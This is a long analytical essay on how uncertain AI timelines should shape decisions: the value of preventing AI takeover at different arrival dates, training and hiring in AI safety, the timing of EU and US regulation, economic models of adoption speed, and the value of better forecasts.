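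Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future it saves would be a good one. Forethought therefore multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill estimated that value for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Each guessed four probabilities, mostly covering the following century, with each one conditional on those before it, and multiplied them. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell:

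| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Power going to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
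| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The future comes out about 30% more valuable under a 2035 arrival than under a 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. (The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four figures multiply to 0.16. That makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045 by Taylor's figures, instead of the 93% in the note.)

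Taylor derived the 76% from estimates of which country would lead and how dangerous each lead would be. For 2027, Taylor gave China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead and the United States 85%. The risk that fewer than 20 people would then control nearly everything was 50% under a Chinese lead and 22% under an American one. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves 76%. For 2045, the chance of a Chinese lead rises to 50%, while the risk under an American lead falls to 7%. Early arrival is therefore less valuable mainly because of the danger of a coup, and late arrival mainly because of the influence of authoritarian governments. Someone who considers a Chinese lead less dangerous than Taylor does would rate late dates higher.

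Taylor and MacAskill describe several of their numbers as guesses they can't fully explain, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could have put the early date first. Their agreement about the ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they discussed the arguments with each other. But they are right to include the value of success in the calculation. In the invented example, making success worth 30 to 50% more in the 2033 case would reduce the relative leverage of 2028 from 3 to between 2 and 2.3, leaving 2028 still slightly ahead. The adjustment matters little to the pathogen institute, since the deaths it tries to prevent would be as bad in 2028 as in 2035.

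Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to concentrate on early dates, because they can probably reduce the risk enough to outweigh the lower value of success. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and funders may later be able to pay for AI researchers. It says people who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively aim for 2045, since their work matters only if there is no takeover, and a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

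The advice to funders makes most sense for very large sums. A grant that lets an experienced researcher start next month pays for direct work, so the argument for focusing on early dates also applies to it. Forethought's early date is now only about a year away, and if it proves right, the people who can still affect the outcome are mostly those already in relevant jobs.

### Whether to take a master's degree

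*Timelines to what?* applies the rule to a career in policy. Instead of asking when a capability will arrive, it asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be years later. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but Greenblatt placed 60% of the important decisions after 2032. The post weights those decisions by leverage:

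| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Suppose someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. A planner who treats the end of 2033 as a deadline would see the two options as equal, because five years at 1.4 times the effect equal seven ordinary years.

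Based on the distribution of important decisions, and assuming work affects only the decisions made in the same period, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 and starting at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Weighting for leverage reverses the order, with about 60 for the degree and 87 for starting at once. The post's author is on a four-year leave from a master's course and probably won't go back.

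The leverage figures come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author says they could be "totally wrong". But fairly large errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion. The degree is the worse choice as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the next eight years. At three times the leverage, the degree would have to double the graduate's effectiveness to be an equally good choice. The conclusion would change for someone who expected less than about 6% of the important decisions to be made before 2029, or who could do useful policy work while studying.

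It is less clear whether the field as a whole should shift towards early dates. *Timelines to what?* suggests that the field probably already divides its effort roughly in line with the weighted shares. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety may be focusing on it too much. Neither gives figures for how the field divides its effort.

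### Hiring, training and slow research

Training in AI safety can take more than a year from application to finish, even when the programme itself lasts three months or less. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes one such programme, and the winter 2027 programme at MATS, a large research fellowship, lasts 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Applications for the MATS programme closed four months before it began, and over 80% of MATS fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months. Someone who applied in September 2026 and stayed on might finish between October 2027 and April 2028, 13 to 19 months later.

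MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. At that rate it would train about 360 people a year, a third the size of the whole field's workforce in 2025. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The true share may be lower if this figure, like the fellowship's 2025 alumni survey, relies on alumni who chose to respond.

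Experienced people can start sooner than less experienced ones. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that, for most generalist roles, a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. Professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build.

Suppose an organisation can use next year's budget to recruit 10 experienced people, train 20 newcomers or run university outreach that eventually produces 40 researchers. Other employers pay their salaries, and nobody leaves. The table shows the years of work each choice would produce before the capability arrives at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2042. The last column gives the sum of these, weighted by the odds and leverage of the 26-person research group. All the numbers are invented.

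| Choice | Work starts | By 2028 | By 2033 | By 2042 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit 10 experienced people | July 2027 | 15 | 65 | 155 | 56 |
| Train 20 newcomers | January 2029 | 0 | 100 | 280 | 73 |
| Outreach producing 40 researchers | January 2033 | 0 | 40 | 400 | 58 |

Training newcomers produces nothing in the 2028 case, but it still comes first because the larger group has time to make up for its late start in the other two cases. The ranking depends heavily on the forecast, however. In April 2026, Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). If the chance of the 2028 case in the example also doubled, to 50%, and the other chances shrank in proportion, recruiting experienced people would come first with 52, followed by newcomers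 with 49 and outreach with 39.

The main risk in recruiting experienced people is that forecasts are biased towards early dates. If the capability arrives in 2042, a field that spent everything on senior recruits will have too few people to succeed them. The recruits' work is unlikely to be wasted, since Forethought expects people who prepare for early dates to be able to move to other problems later.

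Training newcomers is risky when forecasts tend to put a capability's arrival too late, because the newcomers may still be learning if it arrives two years early. Training also requires enough supervisors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations were short of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, and that AI was raising the standard newcomers had to meet. An organisation may therefore have to recruit experienced people first to get the full benefit of training.

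University outreach loses the most when a forecast puts arrival too late. In the example, if the capability arrived at the end of 2032 instead of 2033, outreach would produce no work instead of 40 years of it. Forethought judges outreach to students much less valuable if arrival comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. Outreach can still be worth funding if the eventual gain is large enough. In a comment on Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Todd estimated that people could gain about ten times more leverage by first building skills, organisations or a movement. A tenfold gain with a 50% chance of coming too late would still be worth five times as much as acting at once.

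Long-running research can be left unfinished when a capability arrives sooner than forecast, and it can lose researchers as well as funding when the forecast date is too early. Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, describes people giving up projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spending months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They had ignored what a project would achieve before its peak.

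Ord made a similar calculation about writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, which reduces the book's expected value by 20%. The book is therefore worth writing if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate results. If the chance were 50%, it would have to do more than twice as much good as the immediate project. A research programme that publishes usable results every year needs less of an advantage, because an early arrival would remove only the value of the years it has not yet completed.

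## Timing regulation

Researchers can prepare for AI capabilities to arrive at several possible times, but a law has to specify when a duty begins. Lawmakers can set a fixed date, tie the date to a forecast, or have the duty begin when a test shows that AI has a given capability. Each approach relies on an assumption about lead time, which includes the time needed to draft and pass the rule and for companies and inspectors to prepare.

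### Dates, forecasts and demonstrations

In a hypothetical case, a government wants AI developers to block requests for help designing pathogens. Drafting and passing the law takes 15 months, and companies then need three months to build the filters.

With a fixed date, companies know when they have to be ready. But when lawmakers vote, they have to predict both when the capability will arrive and how long everyone will need to prepare. If the capability arrives a year before the date, nobody has to block anything during that year, and an amendment would take more than a year to pass. If the technical guidance is late, companies reach the date without knowing how to comply.

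A forecast-based law might take effect once an agreed panel estimates more than a 10% chance that the capability will arrive within six months. That leaves enough time to install a safeguard that takes three months, provided the panel can forecast reliably six months ahead. Companies that want to avoid the duty would have a reason to influence the panel. The estimate could also rise above 10% and then fall back below it. Forecasts can move by about two years within months, as Kokotajlo's did in 2026, and no company can install and remove a safeguard each time that happens. Lawmakers could make the duty permanent once the estimate first passes 10%, but then it would remain in force even if that estimate proved to be a false alarm.

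A law triggered by a demonstrated capability takes effect after a test detects that capability, so lawmakers have to assume that the test will work and that little harm will happen before companies comply. For example, one developer might have the capability in month 0, and a test might detect it in month 1. A competitor might have it by month 9, and a model that anyone can download might have it by month 12.

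| | Lawmakers start drafting after the test | Law already passed, and the test activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must comply | Month 19 | Month 4 |
| First developer has no duty for | 19 months | 4 months |
| Competitor has no duty for | 10 months | No time |
| Downloadable model | Released 7 months too early for the law | Covered on release |

Lawmakers therefore still need a forecast even if they base a law on demonstrated capability, because they have to start drafting at least 15 months before the capability exists.

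Lawmakers can close the remaining four-month gap by having the law activate at a lower level of capability. If capabilities double every four months, a test that activates it at half the dangerous level would give companies just enough time. With a 19-month delay, the law would have to activate at about 4% of the dangerous level, where a test might find nothing that seems worth regulating.

### Security rules and labour policy

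In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that security and safety rules should follow demonstrated capabilities, while labour policy should follow observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity. They add that officials should consider whether real-world obstacles might stop attackers from using a dangerous capability.

This works for a capability that spreads quickly only if the law is already in place. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the test has to happen inside the company and the duty must apply before release. Sarma and colleagues accept most of this. They want officials to have trusted access to models before deployment, and their advice to plan security around the shorter timelines itself relies on a forecast.

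Their advice on labour policy depends on disruption taking years. They concede that if AI rapidly automates a broad range of office and professional work, comparable new jobs may not appear soon enough for retraining to help. In a hypothetical case, job losses show up in statistics after six months, and a support programme then takes two years to set up. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, a quarter of them happen before help is available, but if they take only two years, all of them do.

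Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what crossing one means. Sarma and colleagues would rather use milestones to prompt a review, for example when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks or does more than half of AI research. In April 2026, Greenblatt reported that AI could often do massive software tasks if the results were easy to check, so people could already have argued about whether AI had reached the software milestone.

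A review takes time, however. If officials in the pathogen example spent six months reviewing the test result, companies would have to comply in month 10 instead of month 4, and by then the competitor would also have the capability. An automatic trigger seems better for a narrow danger that a test can identify, while a review seems better for something as broad as the automation of research.

### How forecasts enter EU law

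The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control over AI. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code is following the law. The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The European Commission gave 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement of the Act would start.

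Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, requires companies to define tiers of model capability for each systemic risk and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and explain the assumptions and uncertainties.

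METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows why a company itself needs this estimate. One of its tiers covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company following the example would need security against most malicious attackers before developing such a model, and identity checks for users of the model's hacking abilities before releasing it. The company therefore has to start work on security before it has a model to test.

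The measure has weaknesses as a source of forecasts for the regulator. Companies define their own tiers, so a company that sets the next tier very high can honestly give a distant date. The estimates may also go out of date. The Code requires companies to keep their frameworks current, but METR's example provides for a review only once a year or after a material change.

Outsiders will also struggle to check the estimates. CSET points out that companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market. Some publish more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) cites the Code's safety chapter. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)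 is organised around levels of capability. But a regulator deciding when to hire inspectors needs to know when a more dangerous model will exist, which is different from the probability that a model will cause harm.

When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter doubted that the Commission's AI Office could use such information. Its staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. The experts recommended a separate foresight unit.

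The Code also allows companies to base their estimates on surveys and joint forecasts. In March 2026, its signatories discussed combining their estimates. Combined estimates could give the AI Office more information than any one company's estimate, but only if the companies forecast the same event, which is unlikely while each defines its own tiers.

An average could also understate the chance that at least one company will reach a dangerous tier, which is what the regulator needs to know. Suppose five companies each see a 10% chance of reaching that tier by the end of 2027. The average is 10%. The chance that at least one will get there is also 10% if they would all succeed or fail together, but it rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if their chances are independent. The true figure is probably in between, and the AI Office can narrow it down only if it sees the separate estimates and the reasons for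 them.

Evidence from released models could help correct these forecasts. At a meeting with the signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed supporting risk assessments with information about how people use models and how the models behave, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Computation thresholds

When lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, they also in effect predicted that the computing power used in training would continue to identify the models they were worried about. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers can calculate this figure before training begins, so they know in advance whether the duties will apply. But the threshold makes sense only if the lawmakers' prediction holds.

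The drafting experts wrote the Code's safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They said the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the largest model will use ten times the threshold about 18 months after the first model crosses it. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power will cross it about three years after the leader, if its computing power grows at the same rate. By July 2025, according to CSET, the systemic-risk category included GPT-4, a 2023 model, alongside much newer ones.

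Lawmakers could raise the threshold every year in line with the trend, but they would then rely even more on a forecast. Suppose the threshold starts level with the computing power used for the largest model and rises 4.5-fold a year, but that computing power only doubles each year. After three years the threshold will be 11 times the computing power used for the largest model, so the rules will apply to nobody.

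Better training methods create the opposite problem. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the threshold. A government therefore has to keep raising the threshold if it wants to regulate only the leading developers, but keep lowering it if it wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability.

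The Act defines systemic risk in terms of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the experts' proposals are meant to narrow its scope. They suggest updating the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and adding capability criteria. In the pathogen example, a government would do better to use a low computing threshold to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which ones need filters.

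### The EU postponement and the American measures

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under the original Act, most of these duties would have begun in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported that the Council had formally adopted the amendment.

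The forecasts that played a part in this delay were of the EU's own work. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of technical standards and other support tools. Lawmakers had set the original dates assuming that these would be ready in time, so they had underestimated how much lead time their own rules needed. The Commission's explanation for the delay did not depend on AI advancing more slowly than expected. If the timetable had been based on forecasts of AI capabilities, von der Leyen's expectation that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 would have been a reason to keep the original dates.

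Delaying enforcement until companies can interpret their duties is reasonable. But if a law starts only when its standards are ready, anyone who benefits from delay has a reason to slow the standards down. The new fixed dates remove that incentive, though the EU could face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again.

The American measures of June 2026 concern the government's access to models before release. Officials don't need to forecast when a capability will arrive to use this access, because they examine each model once it exists. Access can shorten the time needed to detect a dangerous capability, which was one month in the pathogen example, but not the 15 months needed to pass a law. The government does need a forecast to decide how many testers to hire and what they should know.

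### The economic case for going slowly

In 2023 and 2024 economists began to model how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers depend mainly on how people discover the harm and whether they can undo the adoption.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some sectors that have switched can't go back. With every year that passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. In the simplest version, where the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should switch when

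*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1) × *N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *μ* is the chance that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes a disaster, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that can't switch back, which equals all the future output of the old technology plus damage of *d* times the new output, minus the new output itself. The technologies grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and *ρ* is society's discount rate.

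Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful and, if it is, the average wait for the disaster is 20 years. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to stop, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

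A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology. A net loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or $71, today. At 3.8% growth it is worth $500. The effect varies by stage, and in the equation, the first sector switches after about nine years under the faster growth and about 18 years under the slower. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should also adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

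These long delays depend on how long the harm takes to appear. If a harmful technology caused its disaster after two years on average instead of 20, every sector would switch within about 12 years at 2.6% growth under the same equation. Forecasters disagree over whether major AI capabilities will arrive in one year or ten, so the 40-year figure should not be taken as a recommendation for AI.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the harm it could do to others. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can let low-damage sectors choose freely and make the others wait until a set date.

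### The case for learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objects that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns about harm just by waiting, even if no one uses the technology. Some harms appear only once people use a technology, and society learns nothing about those by delaying its adoption.

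His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If society can undo the adoption, adopting fully at once is worth

*b* − *μ* × *d* + *δ* × (1 − *μ*) × *b*.

Here *μ* is again the chance of harm, and *δ* is how much society values the second period relative to the first. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing to use AI if it proves safe, since society will stop using it if it proves harmful.

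Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9, and a laboratory would have a 50% chance of finding any harm during the first period. With these invented numbers, the best level of adoption in the first period is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learn from use, can undo | Learn from use, can't undo | Learn in a laboratory, can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
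| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If society can learn about AI only by using it and can reverse adoption, it should adopt AI fully even at a 35% chance of harm, despite an expected loss in the first period. If it can learn in a laboratory instead and cannot reverse adoption, it should wait even at a 20% chance of harm. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly because they chose different columns of this table.

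Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that once language models are in secondary schools, they may be impossible to remove even if they harm learning. Gans argues that a laboratory can't show how students and teachers will adapt to AI over several years. If both are right, schools belong in the fourth column, and the best policy would be to let some schools use AI while others wait.

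Help with designing pathogens belongs in the last column. Specialists can test whether a model provides such help without releasing it. Evidence from use would come only from an attack, and by then nobody could undo the release of a downloadable model.

In another paper, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly those that make companies pay for it, outperform advance restrictions in many situations. This finding supports letting courts handle ordinary faults in AI products, but it gives little support for relying on them to prevent a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

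Delay can also be dangerous. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can reduce total risk if stopping development would also be risky. For example, a government that slows the development of AI for vaccine research may prolong the danger from natural diseases.

### Speed limits and the power to reverse

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from waiting. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and stands to gain more from success or lose less from failure than the rest of society. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how its interests differ, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

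That rule caps how fast a company can scale up the technology, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself, using only its own information. For example, the cap might be 10 units this year, then rise to 30 next year if the evidence stays good or remain at 10 if it doesn't. The regulator doesn't need to investigate a company that stops at 6. If a company holds back despite having more to gain than society does, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop later, and society benefits from its caution in either case.

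The regulator would also have no reason to abandon this limit later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, no other rule has both this property and the same worst-case guarantee. They add that the approach still works if researchers are developing ways to make the technology safer, in which case a lower speed also gives them more time.

But their result doesn't show that the limit should be low. If the regulator's own information favours immediate full adoption, the limit has no effect. The model also contains only one company, so it doesn't address the most common objection to slowing down AI, which is that a foreign competitor would ignore the limit.

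All three models also assume that the regulator can act as soon as it learns something. In practice, passing a law takes time, and society may be unable to undo a technology until the law passes. In the two-period example, when AI has a 35% chance of causing harm, adopting it fully is worthwhile only if the government has at least an 80% chance of withdrawing it in time. A government that wants to learn from the use of AI products should therefore give a regulator the power to withdraw them, and do so before they spread.

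## Deciding whether a better forecast is worth paying for

A planner who doesn't know when a capability will arrive can act on the forecasts available now or pay for a better one. The value of information is how much better the planner can expect a decision to turn out if they get the information before deciding. If nothing they might learn would change the decision, the information has no value for that decision.

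*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites an early source for each of the main ways to measure the value of information. Schlaifer (1959) used the average amount of money a planner gains by learning an uncertain fact before choosing. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the gain in expected utility, which can allow for a dislike of risk. Howard (1967) used the buying price, the most the planner should pay for the information.

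These measures give the same result for a planner who cares only about average costs. For any other planner, they can rank two teams differently by how much each would gain from information, even if both teams have the same attitude to risk. An organisation that can afford a forecast for only one team should therefore ask each team for its buying price, which can be compared with the cost of the forecast.

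### Pricing a forecast for the institute

In the invented example, the outside laboratory charges $6 million (*C*) and would prevent $60 million of harm (*L*) if the pathogen capability arrives before July 2028. Under the cost-loss rule, the director should hire the laboratory if the chance of arrival, *p*, is above 10%.

Suppose the director could know for certain whether the capability will arrive in time to matter. The director would then pay the $6 million only when it was needed, which costs *p* × $6 million on average. Without that knowledge, the director's lowest expected cost is the smaller of $6 million and *p* × $60 million. The value of perfect information is the difference between these two expected costs.

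No real forecast is perfect. Suppose a forecast gives an alarm in 80% of the cases where the capability will arrive, and a false alarm in 20% of the cases where it won't.

| Chance of arrival | Expected cost with no more information | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | $2.7 million | $1.02 million |
| 10% | $6 million | $5.4 million | $3.24 million |
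| 30% | $6 million | $4.2 million | $0.12 million |

At 10%, the forecast gives an alarm 26% of the time (8% correct and 18% false), so the director pays the laboratory $1.56 million on average. It misses 2% of cases, which costs another $1.2 million. The total is $2.76 million, or $3.24 million less than deciding without the forecast.

Information is worth most when the chance of arrival is 10%, because the director then has no reason to prefer either choice and almost any news would decide it. At 5% the director would decline to hire the laboratory and would usually be right. At 30% the director would hire it, and only a very reassuring forecast could justify changing that decision. If the imperfect forecast gives no alarm, the chance drops from 30% to 9.7%, just under the 10% threshold, so declining saves almost nothing on average.

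The forecast has value only when the chance of arrival is between about 3% and 31%. The institute's own estimate was 27% to 33%, so the director might reasonably refuse to pay anything for the forecast. Perfect information would still be worth about $4 million.

When the director would otherwise hire the laboratory, the value of a forecast is

*C* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) − (*L* − *C*) × *p* × (1 − *a*),

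where *a* is the share of arrivals it catches and *f* is the share of other cases in which it gives a false alarm. The first term is the fees saved when the director rightly declines, and the second is the extra cost of the arrivals that the forecast misses. At 30%, these are $3.36 million and $3.24 million.

A less accurate forecast can be worth more. Suppose a more nervous forecaster catches 95% of arrivals but gives false alarms in half of the other cases. At a 30% chance of arrival, this forecaster is right only 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the first, but the nervous forecast is worth $1.29 million, more than ten times as much as the first forecaster's. At a 10% chance, the nervous forecast is worth less, at $2.43 million compared with $3.24 million. A buyer should therefore work out which mistakes would be expensive before comparing forecasters' scores.

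### What accuracy has been worth in other fields

Some of the best measurements of a forecast's value come from hurricanes. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each county, they compared forecast and actual wind speeds, and looked at federal spending on protection before the storm and at damage and recovery spending afterwards.

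Officials acted on the forecasts. Counties where forecasters expected hurricane-force winds received $36 million more for protection than counties where they expected weaker winds. When forecasters underestimated the wind by 10 metres per second, a county suffered $220 million more damage than it would have with the same wind and a correct forecast, and the federal government spent $20 million more on its recovery.

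Molina and Rudik could not observe everything people did to prepare, such as boarding up windows. They showed that they could still calculate the value of accuracy from how later costs varied with the squared forecast error and how uncertain each forecast had been. They estimate that improvements since 2007, when a national programme to improve hurricane forecasts began, have cut total costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. That is more than the government spent on all weather forecasting in 2015. Over the same period, wind-speed errors fell from 13–20 miles per hour to 9–13, according to a graph in NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*.

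The dollar figure is less certain than the percentage. In an earlier draft, Molina and Rudik (2023) also found a 19% reduction but valued it at $5 billion per hurricane. In surveys, households in areas exposed to hurricanes valued the recent improvements at about $300 million a year in total. At $2 billion per hurricane and 1.7 hurricanes a year, the measured benefit is $3.4 billion a year, more than ten times as much. People may not know what a forecast is worth to them, so asking users may be a poor way to price AI forecasts.

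Everyday temperature forecasts also save lives. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compared American deaths with weather forecasts over 12 years. More people died when the weather was more extreme than forecast, but no fewer died when it was milder than forecast. Because the harm from one kind of error isn't offset by the other, accuracy is valuable even if forecasts are right on average. The paper estimates that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year, and that the public would pay $112 billion for this over the rest of the century.

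In *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty*, Mori and Shiogama (2018) asked what it would be worth to know how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. They used an economic model to compare three cases: governments know the answer before they choose their policies, they choose once and never revise, or they act, learn from temperature records and then adjust.

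Information was worth much more under a stricter climate target. Gradual learning was also valuable, even when some uncertainty remained. Mori and Shiogama estimate that by 2039 temperature records could remove more than 60% of the uncertainty about warming in the 2090s.

Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge calculated that better information about a related measure, the transient climate response, could be worth $10 trillion, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015). Cooke et al. (2015) explain how a more accurate satellite system could create such value. If governments would adopt a stricter policy in response to fast warming, the satellites would let them do so sooner, and if warming proved slow, they could avoid expensive measures they didn't need.

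### One-off events without a track record

The reasoning in these studies applies to AI better than their numbers do. Molina and Rudik had 31 storms, many counties in each and a record of the forecasts, but a dangerous AI capability may arrive only once. Older AI forecasts aren't encouraging either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions.

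A forecast is hard to price without a track record. In the institute's example, the chance of arrival is 30%, and forecasters raise false alarms in 20% of the cases with no arrival. A forecaster who catches 79% of arrivals is then worth nothing, while one who catches 95% is worth $2.55 million. The director has fewer than ten past cases to judge by, and even ten would barely distinguish the two.

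Sarma and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This should at least expose persistent mistakes. They describe an experiment, begun by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021, in which both AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the AI researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Even so, a buyer should pay less for a long-range forecast than the forecaster's short-range record seems to justify.

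Climate sensitivity is a closer parallel to AI than hurricanes are, because there is only one planet to observe. However, the climate estimates come from models and depend on what the modellers assumed about damage and policy. The modellers also assumed that governments would act on what they learned. Molina and Rudik showed that officials respond to hurricane forecasts, but nobody has shown the same for AI forecasts on a comparable scale.

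### Cook's calculation for AI safety spending

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) is the most direct attempt to value better AI forecasts. It extends Cook and Corlouer's model of how fast a funder should spend, and compares two forecasts of AGI. The early one has a median of 2027 and gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030. The later one, taken from Metaculus, has a median of 2039 and gives a 50% chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2060.

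Cook worked out the best spending plan for each forecast, then calculated how well each plan would do if the other forecast were right. The score is the chance that AGI goes well, with later successes counting for a little less. In a second version of the model, a team has capacity instead of money, and chooses between building up that capacity, for example by training and hiring, and using it on work that directly reduces risk. The results for medium difficulty are:

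| What the planner divides | Correct forecast | Score with the wrong plan | Score with the right plan | Gain from correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Median 2027 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Median 2039 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Median 2027 | 0.113 | 0.134 | 19% |
| Capacity | Median 2039 | 0.148 | 0.217 | 47% |

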